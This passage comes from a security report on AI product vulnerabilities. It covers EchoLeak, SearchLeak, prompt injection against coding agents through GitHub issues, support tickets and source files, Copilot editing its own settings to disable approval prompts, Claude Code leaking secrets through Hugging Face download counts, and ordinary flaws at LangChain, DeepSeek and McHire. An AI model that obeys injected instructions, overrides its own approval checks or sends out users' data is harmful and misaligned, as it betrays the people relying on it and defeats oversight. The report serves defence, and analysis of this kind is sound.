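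### Whether "LLM scope violation" is a new kind of flaw

Aim called the fault behind EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation" (unrelated to the scope of a bounty programme). Ravia defines it as a case where an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He thinks "prompt injection" is too broad a term to build defences on, and compares it to "buffer overflow", which covers a family of memory bugs. Naming one type, the stack overflow, helped engineers develop a specific protection against it.

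EchoLeak exploits an old kind of fault. Ravia compares the model to a Unix "suid" program, which runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. An underprivileged user who gets such a program to open a protected file is exploiting a confused deputy, as in Hardy's compiler story from 1988. The way the data got out wasn't new either. Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and Microsoft had already blocked an earlier leak through Markdown images, reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger. Microsoft filed EchoLeak in the CVE list under the existing category for injection flaws.

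Ravia's term usefully places the failure at the point where an outsider's instruction first reaches internal data, before anything has left. But his definition is hard to turn into a check. A model computes over everything in its context, so there is no obvious separate step of "attending" to trusted data that a guardrail could block. A check would therefore depend mostly on whether the user gave "explicit consent". Suppose a supplier emails five questions about an order and an employee tells Copilot to draft the answers. The supplier's text now directs the model to company data, as the employee wanted. If the fifth question asks what a rival supplier charges, she probably hasn't consented to answering it, but a rule based only on where text came from can't distinguish it from the other four questions in the same email.

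The term therefore seems to be a new name for the confused deputy problem when the deputy is a model. Aim had developed guardrails against scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to present these violations as a new threat.

The claim that EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind holds up better when stated narrowly. Ravia says that in earlier attacks the user had to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or the attacker could extract only very restricted data, whereas EchoLeak worked against a widely used product with its defences running. Reddy and Gujral write that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak because there had been no confirmed breaches. That goes too far, since EchoLeak had no confirmed victims either.

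### Defences proposed in the AAAI case study

Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, used public material to consider which controls would have broken the attack chain. They had no part in finding the flaw. They present their answers in a table of defences and attack steps. One sentence about the table mentions "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the table is best read as informed opinion.

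Their first proposal is to partition the prompt by putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to obey anything between them. Microsoft has a more elaborate version called Spotlighting, which can also insert a special character between all the words of an outside text or encode the whole text. Microsoft (2025) classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. The experiments by Ye and colleagues also suggest this.

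Controlling access by provenance, meaning where a text came from, is more promising. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the employee asked for it. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak then "fails by design", but their grid marks this defence as failing to stop the zero-click leak. The written claim is more convincing, because an email that never enters the prompt can't direct the model. But people often want both kinds of source at once. For example, an employee who asks whether this week's customer complaints match a known fault needs both outside mail and internal records.

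They also want software to treat the model's answer as untrusted until it has passed a gate that allows only a safe subset of Markdown and links to approved domains, and scans for passwords and personal data. An allowlist of this kind would have caught the labelled links because it rejects any form it doesn't recognise, whereas Microsoft's redaction removed only the forms it knew about.

Reddy and Gujral's last main proposal is a stricter CSP that names only the domains the page needs and avoids wildcards, which cover every address under a domain. A shorter list would have left Aim with fewer services to search. But a browser applies the policy only to its own request, and in EchoLeak that request went to Teams, a Microsoft service that a strict list might well have kept. They also recommend hardening any server that fetches addresses, for example by blocking private network addresses and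 long chains of redirects. Those measures mostly protect a company's internal network, and the attacker's server could have had an ordinary public address. A proxy that fetches a picture only if the address has a valid, short-lived signature, also listed in their grid, fits the case better. This works as long as the application doesn't automatically sign whatever the model writes.

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails however the model behaves. Its guidance *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed. If they do, the controls that stop data from leaving matter most. In EchoLeak, those controls were ordinary web software that Microsoft could have repaired without improving the model.

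### SearchLeak and the limits of the earlier fix

A year later, the security company Varonis also used a picture to get data out of Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began with a link to Microsoft's own website. The link opened Copilot's enterprise search and immediately ran a prefilled query. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms, so when an employee clicked the link, Copilot searched her mailbox and wrote the subject line of an email into the address of a picture. Subject lines can be valuable because some services put one-time login codes in them. According to Varonis, the attack could also reach the text of emails, calendar entries and company files.

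Microsoft's software wrapped the answer in a code block to make it harmless, so that the browser would show the picture's markup as text. But it added the code block only after the model had finished writing, and Copilot displays its answers as they are written. The browser requested the picture as soon as its address appeared, before the code block was added. Web engineers call this a race condition. The bug in Anthropic's classifier trial was a similar mismatch between a check and a streamed answer.

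The CSP blocked the attacker's server, as it had in 2025, but allowed every address under bing.com. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches an image from any address a user supplies. As in the Teams trick, the browser contacted a Microsoft service, in this case Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen title in the address.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for SearchLeak, came out on 4 June, when Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its servers. Microsoft knew of no exploitation. It rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5. (The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* puts that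 entry at 6.5 too.)

The click accounts for less than half of the gap between SearchLeak's 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3. If EchoLeak had required a click but was otherwise the same, it would have scored 8.2 under the CVSS formula. The rest of the gap is there because Microsoft judged that SearchLeak stayed within one component and did not affect integrity. Yet both attacks sent an employee's private data to an attacker's server in the address of an image.

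In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft wrote that it responds to each report by protecting against "the general class of issues, including variants". SearchLeak is good evidence that Microsoft hadn't done this for the route by which data left Copilot. The list of trusted image domains that Ravia published in 2025 already included everything under bing.com. Anyone checking that list for services that fetch addresses on request should have found Bing's image search fairly soon, because it fetches pictures from addresses. Microsoft may have looked and missed it, but the route stayed open for at least a year.

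Microsoft had also been warned about this entry method in August 2025, when it received a report of Reprompt. In that attack, Varonis used the same kind of prefilled link against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Varonis was surprised that the technique worked in the enterprise product, which is supposed to have stronger guardrails.

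SearchLeak does not show that the EchoLeak fix failed to stop the attack it was made for, because SearchLeak used no email and got past the output check by timing rather than by an unusual form of link. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw, an information disclosure from October 2025 with the same 9.3 score as EchoLeak, but no mechanism has been published, so it is unclear whether it was a variant. UNU, the United Nations University, describes CoSnitch, a one-click leak in Copilot Personal. Varonis found it by repeatedly asking Copilot why it had blocked an action, until its answers revealed how to get around the block.

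SearchLeak also exposes a gap in the defences proposed after EchoLeak, because the attacker's text arrived in the search box as if the employee had typed it. Tags around outside mail wouldn't have marked it, and under a provenance rule it would have counted as the employee's own request. Making the employee press a key before Copilot runs a query that came from a link would be a simple remedy for that step, although some people would press it without reading. Varonis concentrates on the later steps, advising companies to make output safe at the moment the browser displays it and to treat any trusted domain that fetches addresses for users as a possible way for data to get out.

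## Coding agents hijacked through issues, tickets and tool connectors

Aim had to combine an unusual image link with a Teams server to get data out with EchoLeak, because Microsoft 365 Copilot could only write an answer. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent mode can edit files, run commands and publish text on a developer's behalf. An attacker who gets an instruction into the model's input can often carry out the rest of the attack through the agent's ordinary tools.

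### How an agent calls a tool

A model can open files and query databases only through the application, which gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model writes a short structured request, such as the name of a tool for reading bug reports and the name of a project. If the application allows the request, it runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues. This loop may run dozens of times for one question from the user. An attacker who can write part of one result can therefore try to steer the model's next request.

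Many tools reach outside services through a connector, usually a server built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The user typically sets up the connector once with a token, which works like a password, and the connector attaches it to every request. The outside service receives a valid request and checks only what the user's account may do. It can't distinguish a request that began with the user from one that began with a stranger's text the model has just read, so the agent is a confused deputy.

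When a model requests a tool call, many applications by default ask the user to approve it before the tool runs, but they usually also let the user approve a tool permanently. An agent that runs on a server overnight has nobody to ask, so whoever configures it has to decide in advance which calls to allow.

Four parties therefore share responsibility. The model maker trains the model to ignore strangers' instructions, the application maker decides which tool calls need approval, the connector maker decides what the tools can do, and the user chooses the access token and how closely to watch the agent.

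### A public issue that exposed private repositories

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. Anyone with an account can normally post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how one such issue led an agent to publish private information.

The security company's researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat app, through GitHub's official connector. Then they posted an issue on the game with hidden instructions to gather information about its author. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it also read the private repositories. It then put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change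 to a project's code) on the public game, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

*Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the connector worked on the user's account and so gave the agent access to the user's private information. The connector had no bug, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone by patching its server. The user had connected an entire account to an agent that needed one repository. Anthropic had made both the model that followed the issue and the application, which asks before each call by default but lets people choose "Always Allow". According to Invariant, many people choose that option and stop watching what the agent does. GitHub had built a connector that could read private repositories and write to public ones in the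 same session.

Invariant recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that Invariant's own commercial software can enforce. The rule would have stopped this leak, but it also blocks legitimate jobs such as copying a fix from one project to another. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began scanning the connector's traffic to and from public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets. The scanning helps with stolen credentials but would not detect other private information, such as a salary.

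This was a demonstration on the researchers' own repositories, and so was a very similar one a year later, which Levi describes in *GitLost* (July 2026). It targeted GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run an agent automatically, without a user prompt, when something happens in a repository. The issue was written as a plausible request from a sales executive. Once an automated step had assigned it to someone, the agent fetched a file from a private repository in the same organisation and posted it as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by adding one word. The agent could read the private file only because the workflow had permission to read the organisation's other repositories.

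### A support ticket that reached the whole database

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises an attack devised by the security company General Analysis that needs only one connector and one database. Supabase hosts databases for app developers, including many "vibe coders", who build software mainly by telling an AI what they want. In the attack, an app's customer files a support ticket that contains instructions for an agent. Later, a developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to list the latest tickets. The model reads the customer's text, queries a table of secret tokens and writes them into the ticket, where the customer can read them.

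The customer couldn't have read that table directly. Supabase databases can use row-level security, which limits the rows each user may see, but the agent connected through a "service role" with full rights. Willison wrote that this role bypasses row-level security. Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), denied that the connector bypasses it. The two statements are compatible, because the database enforced its rules correctly and those rules exempted the agent's role. Supabase acknowledged that the connector had run with higher privileges in this case.

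General Analysis built the scenario as a demonstration, and Supabase said no customer had reported losing data this way. The person who wrote Supabase's reply at first wanted to object to the set-up because no security team would have approved it, but he then accepted that many customers work alone and build directly on their live databases. He was right to accept this. Although the user made the riskiest choice here, a connector maker that knows how its users work can give them safer defaults.

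Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had checked that even weaker models, which are easier to fool, resisted the attack. It had also experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Read-only mode gives a firmer guarantee because the connector runs its queries as a database user who can't change anything. The agent could still have read the tokens, but it couldn't have written them into the ticket. An agent with a web browser or a second connector might send them out another way, and Supabase still calls prompt injection the main concern in this mode. Supabase recommends read-only mode "by default" in the connector's current documentation, but users have to turn it on by adding a setting to the connector's address. People who build without a security team are probably the least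 likely to do that.

Supabase's main advice is to keep agents away from live data and give them a test database, or a copy with personal details removed.

### How Copilot turned off its own approval prompts

In the Pacman and support ticket attacks, an attentive user could have refused a tool call. A flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, let an attacker turn off the approval prompt. Johann Rehberger, who had also reported the earlier leak through Markdown images to Microsoft, describes the flaw in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*.

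Rehberger noticed that Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, could create and change files in the open project without asking, saving the changes to disk immediately instead of showing them for review. One of these files held the project's settings, which included an experimental option to approve all the agent's actions automatically. The option worked in the ordinary version of the editor.

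Rehberger put instructions in a source code file, though a web page, an issue or a tool result would also have worked. When the developer asked Copilot about the file, the model changed the setting and Copilot stopped asking for approval. The model could then run any command on the developer's computer. Rehberger first had it open the calculator, a customary and harmless way to prove that an attack can run commands, and later had it download malware and connect to a server that controls infected machines. He also noted that the attack could spread like a virus, because the hijacked agent could copy the instructions into other projects. Instructions written in invisible text worked several times but were unreliable, and models often refused to follow them.

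Microsoft, which owns GitHub, bears most of the responsibility as the application maker. The attack needed neither a connector nor a reckless approval from the developer. It did manipulate the model, but that would have mattered much less if Microsoft had stored the approval setting somewhere the agent couldn't write to.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft said it was already tracking the issue and patched it in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk had found it independently. In a November post collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, Marzuk wrote that he had bypassed the patch and that Microsoft had released another fix, under CVE-2025-64660. Embrace The Red had warned that, besides the settings file, Copilot could write files that tell the editor which tasks to run or which connectors to start, and could overwrite the configuration of other agents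 in the same project.

STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists a score of 7.8 out of 10 for the flaw. The score is based on a local attack that depends on the user, even though the planted text can come from anywhere on the internet. Neither that page nor MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* reports any exploitation by real attackers.

### Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard

By 2026 many projects ran coding agents automatically, for example to sort each new issue. At the Black Hat security conference that August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that he studied the agents in their makers' own GitHub repositories, so the companies could not blame careless customers.

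The Anthropic attack began with an issue that mentioned Claude and contained injected instructions. The workflow held a GitHub token and a key to Anthropic's paid service. Since nobody was present to approve each action, Anthropic had approved a set of tools in advance. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, Arent's notes from attending the talk, describes three rounds of attacks and fixes over about three months.

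In the first round, Claude could run a few commands of git, the program that tracks changes to code. Anthropic had written 23 checks, including ones for the characters attackers use to insert a second command. Meged needed none of those characters, because a documented git option let him name another program to start, and through it he could take every secret the workflow held. In response, Anthropic removed most of the agent's access to the command line.

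Claude Code still ran more than 40 read-only commands without asking. A second list was supposed to confine these commands to the project folder, but it omitted some, which the agent could use to read files anywhere on the machine. Anthropic first replied that this was outside its threat model. Meged then read the secrets and got them out through a feature that published tool call results, and Anthropic closed that channel.

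Meged could then read the secrets but had no obvious way to send them out. Claude Code's web-fetching tool normally asked permission before visiting a site, but it didn't ask for about 98 sites that Anthropic considered safe, most of them used for reading documentation. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and see how often each has been downloaded. Meged created 64 repositories there, one for each character the secret could contain, and had the agent fetch the one that matched the secret's first character. He saw which download count rose, then repeated the process until he had the whole secret. EchoLeak and SearchLeak exploited a similar mistake by Microsoft, which trusted entire domains where outsiders could trigger actions.

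Anthropic patched this last route, now tracked as CVE-2026-54316, in version 2.1.163. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates its severity 6.0 under the current version of CVSS, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* rates it 9.1 under the older version 3.1. According to Wiz, Novee reported the flaw through HackerOne. The amount of any bounty does not appear to be public.

Anthropic made the model and the application, chose the default permissions and ran the agent on its own code. This is the most informative case of 2026 because it can't be blamed, as such failures usually are, on users setting the agent up badly. It was still a demonstration, and Arent gives no figures for how often the model followed the injected text.

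Google had turned off approvals for its issue-sorting agent, which ran whenever any GitHub user opened an issue. It had removed the secrets from the process where the agent ran commands, but the agent could still read them from the parent process. Google later redesigned Gemini CLI's trust checks. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* credits Meged and Devansh Batham with reporting a Gemini CLI flaw and lists no exploitation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) scores the flaw 10.0 under the current CVSS and 7.8 under version 3. That record describes a malicious configuration file, so it may not cover every step Meged showed.

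Some earlier reports of this kind did earn bounties. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins researchers hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through text such as comments. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that all three companies paid, but none issued a CVE or a public advisory. A team running an old version would have had little reason to think it needed to update.

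### What would have stopped these attacks

Better training could in principle have stopped all of these attacks by keeping the model from being fooled. The other defences limit what happens after it has been fooled, and how much they help depends on the case.

| Attack | Narrower permissions | Approval prompts | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub connector | A token for the public repository alone leaves nothing private to leak | Work if the user reads each call | A sandbox on the user's computer doesn't protect data held at GitHub |
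| Supabase and Cursor | Read-only mode blocks the write to the ticket | Work if the developer reads each query | A test database contains no real tokens |
| Copilot in VS Code | The agent can't write to settings files | Work if they also cover file edits | A container confines the damage to what is inside it |
| Claude Code workflow | Fewer secrets in the workflow leave less to steal | Nobody is there to answer | Strict network limits block the visit to Hugging Face |

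Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In 2025, GitHub's Michael Stepankin found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model he tested, but he could still trick it reliably, The Stack reported. In Anthropic's 2026 test of Claude Code, where a second model reviewed each action, all 720 injection attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be about 0.4%. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would have a better than 85% chance of succeeding at least once, and posting an issue is free. The success rate also depends heavily on how the attacks are written, as the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues showed.

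Approval prompts leave the decision to a person, and most participants in Anthropic's approval experiment failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command. An approval can also cover more than people realise. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that a developer who trusts a project folder in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI also trusts every later change to it. Someone who alters the project months later can run code on the developer's machine without a new prompt, and the vendors call this intended behaviour. Adversa AI showed that pressing Enter once in Claude Code can start a connector that comes with the project and has all the developer's permissions. The prompt does not appear in unattended runs.

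Cursor had a flaw that let a project run commands before the developer had agreed to trust it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, the company fixed it in three days and then closed the report as "informative". Bounty programmes normally use that label for reports that need no action, so it is an odd choice for a flaw the company fixed so quickly.

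When a user permanently approves a command, Claude Code saves it to a file, including any passwords typed in it, and some developers publish that file with their code. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

The case for narrower permissions is the strongest, because they don't depend on the model recognising an attack or on a person paying attention. They also help when there is no attacker. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. The agents posted the screenshots themselves. An agent without permission to publish couldn't have posted them, whereas a detector for injected instructions would have found nothing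 if no stranger had written any. However, developers want agents that can do many things without stopping, and each restriction rules out some useful job.

Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and the network. It fails when something outside the sandbox trusts what the agent produces inside it. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) focuses on this weakness. For example, an agent might write a harmless-looking file inside the sandbox, and an ordinary program on the developer's computer might later read it and act on it.

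Developers can also isolate one model from another. Supabase suggests a design called CaMeL for companies that control the whole system. One model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools, and another plans the work and calls the tools without reading that text. OpenAI's issue-sorting workflow, the third of Meged's targets, roughly followed this design. The first run of Codex classified the stranger's issue, ordinary code checked the classification, and a second run with a GitHub token applied the label. But both runs shared a folder. According to Arent, the first run could leave a file there that the second would load as instructions, and the code checked only the classification. OpenAI gave each run a separate copy of the project and made the sandbox read-only.

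## Ordinary software flaws behind AI products

OpenAI's issue-sorting workflow trusted a file that an earlier run of Codex could have written. LangChain, a popular open-source framework for building applications on language models, had a comparable flaw in its ordinary code. It saved data that a model had helped to write, and later read parts of it back as trusted objects. To exploit this, an attacker only needed the model to pass hostile data to that code. In other cases, such as a database that the Chinese company DeepSeek left open to the internet, the model played no part.

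### How LangChain came to trust a model's text

A running program keeps its working data in memory as objects. An object for a conversation might hold the messages, the name of the model and the settings for connecting to it. To save the object or send it elsewhere, the program turns it into text, a process called serialisation. Deserialisation rebuilds the object from the text.

If a program rebuilds whatever objects a text describes, anyone who can write the text gets some control over the program, because building an object can run code or contact a server. Security engineers have known about this flaw for many years, and the standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as "deserialization of untrusted data".

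LangChain's saved text mixes objects with plain data, so LangChain marks its own objects with a reserved label, "lc". Plain data can contain the same label, by accident or because somebody put it there. The saving code should escape such data by wrapping it so that the loading code doesn't treat it as an object, but LangChain's code left out that step. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found the omission, now numbered CVE-2025-68664, in December 2025. It had gone unnoticed for two and a half years, according to Cyata (2025). Other researchers had mostly looked at LangChain's tools and integrations. Porat was checking the code that loads objects, the obvious place for such a flaw, but the missing step was in the code that saves them.

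An outsider can reach this code through the model. LangChain stores extra fields, such as metadata, with each reply, and a prompt injection can influence what goes into some of them. Suppose a customer's message to a support assistant built on LangChain gets the model to put data with the reserved label into one of those fields. The application saves the reply in its message history. When it loads the history again, LangChain mistakes the customer's data for one of its own objects and builds that object.

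An application could be exposed even if its developer never called the loading function, because several common LangChain features call it internally. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), lists twelve ways of using LangChain that left an application exposed, including some kinds of streaming, message history and caching.

### Secrets, severity and the patch

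Applications often keep passwords and keys in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. LangChain had a special object that represented a secret. When LangChain loaded one, by default it looked up the environment variable named in the text and filled in the value. An attacker who guessed the variable's name could therefore insert a company's key for a paid model service into the conversation, and could read the key if the application showed them the result.

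Porat also found a way to steal secrets without seeing any replies. LangChain would build only objects on an approved list, and most of those did nothing harmful when created. However, one that connects to Amazon's Bedrock model service sent a web request as soon as LangChain built it. The attacker could choose where the request went and include a secret in it. EchoLeak had also sent data out through a web request.

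Porat originally aimed to run code on the server, which bounty programmes usually reward more highly. The approved list included a template that could run code when the application filled it in, but loading the template alone didn't trigger this. Cyata suspected that a direct route existed but hadn't confirmed one.

GitHub, which issued the CVE number, scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10. NIST scored it 8.2 in NVD, the US vulnerability database, and Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives that figure. The two assessments differ only on whether the damage reaches beyond the component that contains the flaw. GitHub's view that it does seems more realistic, since the stolen keys give access to accounts with other services. GitHub and NIST both rate the attack as easy and as needing no account. CVSS does not measure how often an attacker can steer a model into carrying the data, so the scores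 fit best where an application passes a stranger's data directly to the faulty code.

LangChain's maintainers acknowledged the report within a day and published patched versions, 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, less than three weeks later. The patch added the missing escape. It also turned off the automatic lookup of secrets, shortened the list of objects that LangChain builds by default, and blocked the risky kind of template. These extra changes could break existing applications, but they limit the damage if someone finds another way to inject an object.

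Porat received $4,000 through the bounty platform huntr. Cyata reports that LangChain's previous awards there had not exceeded $125. The framework had about 98 million downloads in the month before the advisory, though this isn't a count of users, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. The two programs have very different budgets, and the harms are hard to compare, but $4,000 is not much for a critical flaw in the core of such a widely used framework.

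### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, while DeepSeek's R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked what DeepSeek had exposed to the internet. Within minutes, they found a database that required no password. Most of the about 30 subdomains they found seemed harmless, but two hosts also answered on ports (numbered channels for network traffic) that websites don't normally use, and the database was accessible through those ports.

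Anyone who found DeepSeek's database could run SQL commands on it from a browser page. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. The number of conversations could be far lower, because software often writes several log entries for each request.

That figure is the number of entries an intruder could have reached. Wiz ran only commands that showed what the database contained. Its researchers must have seen some entries to describe them, but Wiz doesn't say how many they read. They thought an intruder might also have been able to read files from the server, depending on its settings, but they didn't try. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else had found it first.

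### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

The man with the account number, who read other people's mail by changing one digit, has a close real counterpart. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants talk to a chatbot called Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, two security researchers, became curious about it in mid-2025 after reading complaints on Reddit that Olivia was giving nonsensical answers. They describe what they found in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

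The researchers applied for a job and tried prompt injection on the chatbot, Olivia. This failed, apparently because the bot could choose only from prepared responses. They then noticed a small login link for Paradox's staff and entered "123456" as both username and password, which gave them administrator access to a test restaurant.

The password alone exposed very little, because the restaurant's employees were all Paradox staff. But when Carroll and Curry applied for one of its test jobs and opened their own application, they saw that the page fetched it by number, roughly 64,185,742. They lowered the number by one and received a real applicant's details, because the server had not checked whether their account was allowed to view that record. Web engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. The data included names, email addresses, phone numbers and a token for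 logging in as the applicant.

Carroll and Curry concluded that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox disputed this in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), saying that the records were chats rather than job applications and that most were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. If Paradox is right, fewer than about 32 million records contained personal data, and the number of people could be smaller because some will have applied more than once. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal information.

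McDonald's said the effect was limited because the researchers had viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM. Carroll and Curry viewed so few because they were careful. The number of records they could have viewed is a better guide to the flaw's severity, because a thief would have kept counting down through them.

Paradox was confident that no other outsider had used the test account, which nobody had logged into since 2019. But Carroll and Curry say that anyone with a McHire account and access to any inbox could have read the records, including a restaurant manager using their own password. Paradox doesn't say whether it checked for that kind of access. Krebs on Security (2025) also questioned the company's description of the lapse as isolated, pointing to recent security breaches involving its employees in Vietnam.

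Paradox published no security contact, so the researchers had trouble reporting the flaw and emailed people more or less at random. Once they got through, the password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had fixed everything. It then promised a contact address and a bug bounty programme.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

These researchers stopped once they had shown what was possible. But on 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of its own AI tools as part of the theft. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

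*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool he had found through a search engine. Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they posed as an employer and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. They interviewed him several times and sent him a coding test that contained malware.

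On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

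People disagree about how much the tool mattered. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's AI rather than the attacker's. In his view, the other steps, such as the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, were all classic and did not require a model.

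According to Constantin's timeline, the tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others, and they used stolen credentials for the rest of the attack. Her opening gives the tool a larger role, saying the hackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets. Futurism's headline for Landymore's report (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, goes further. It is hard to reconcile with the two infections Constantin describes, which came from a tampered download and a fake employer's test.

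It is unclear what the tool did on 20 October. The attackers may have tricked a model into misusing its access, as in the attacks on coding agents. Or they may have used the engineer's infected computer to give the tool commands that it was built to accept from him. In the second case no model failed, and the attackers could have used any internal program with the same access. Either way, the obvious remedy is to give the tool less access. Segal also recommends that engineers run strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards. That would have stopped the coding test from infecting a work computer.

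### Flaws that work every time

The open database, the missing access check and the LangChain bug are deterministic, meaning the same steps give the same result every time. Prompt injections and jailbreaks are usually probabilistic, so the same text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A triager needs a success rate to judge an injection, but one successful request was enough to prove that McHire had no access check. Determinism also lets an attacker collect millions of records with a short script, without expecting any request to fail.

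LangChain's case combines the two kinds. A model may or may not write the reserved label into the right field, but once the label is there, the unpatched code always fails to escape it. Engineers can reproduce that failure without a model by passing in the data directly. They can also fix it without making the model more resistant to injection, because if the saving code escapes the label properly, this attack fails even when the injection succeeds.

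Each of these flaws also has an identifiable cause. DeepSeek's database had no login. McHire had two faults, an old password and a missing check, and each needed its own repair. After adding the check, a programmer can write an automatic test that requests another person's record and confirms that the request is refused, then run it on every new version. Anthropic had no equivalent after the Amazon jailbreak, and could only train a classifier to catch most uses of the technique.

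One patch may not fully close such a flaw. LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related bug and needed its own fix. In May 2026 LangChain issued another patch for the Python version, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026). Some older features were still loading data with the broadest list of permitted objects, and crafted data could again get around the escaping, by a different path. Three of the affected features had been on the 2025 list. A company that had installed only the December update was still exposed if it used the affected features and passed them unchecked structured data from strangers.

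A patch fixes one flaw, but the same mistake can turn up elsewhere in the code. This also happened to Microsoft, which closed the web-software steps in EchoLeak and then missed a similar route through Bing. Still, programmers can search a codebase for the finite number of places that load saved objects, while nobody can list all the ways to word a prompt injection.

A patch also has to be installed wherever the flawed software runs. DeepSeek and Paradox repaired their own servers, which protected everyone at once. LangChain is a library inside other companies' products, so each company has to install the new version. Until it does, the flaw Porat found can be exploited as reliably as before. Cyata warns that a team may not be running the version it thinks it has.

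### Whether any of this is AI security

A sceptic could say that these are ordinary software flaws at AI companies, and that calling them AI security mainly helps firms sell products. Cyata sells oversight of AI agents and Wiz sells cloud security, and each ended its account with a pitch or an invitation to continue the conversation. The objection has force, since any company could leave a database open the way DeepSeek did.

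If DeepSeek and McHire had used an ordinary web form instead of a model, DeepSeek's database would still have been open, and McHire would still have let people retrieve records by number. Ordinary software flaws therefore caused both exposures. The model does affect what leaks, though, because people type things into a chatbot that they would not put in an order form.

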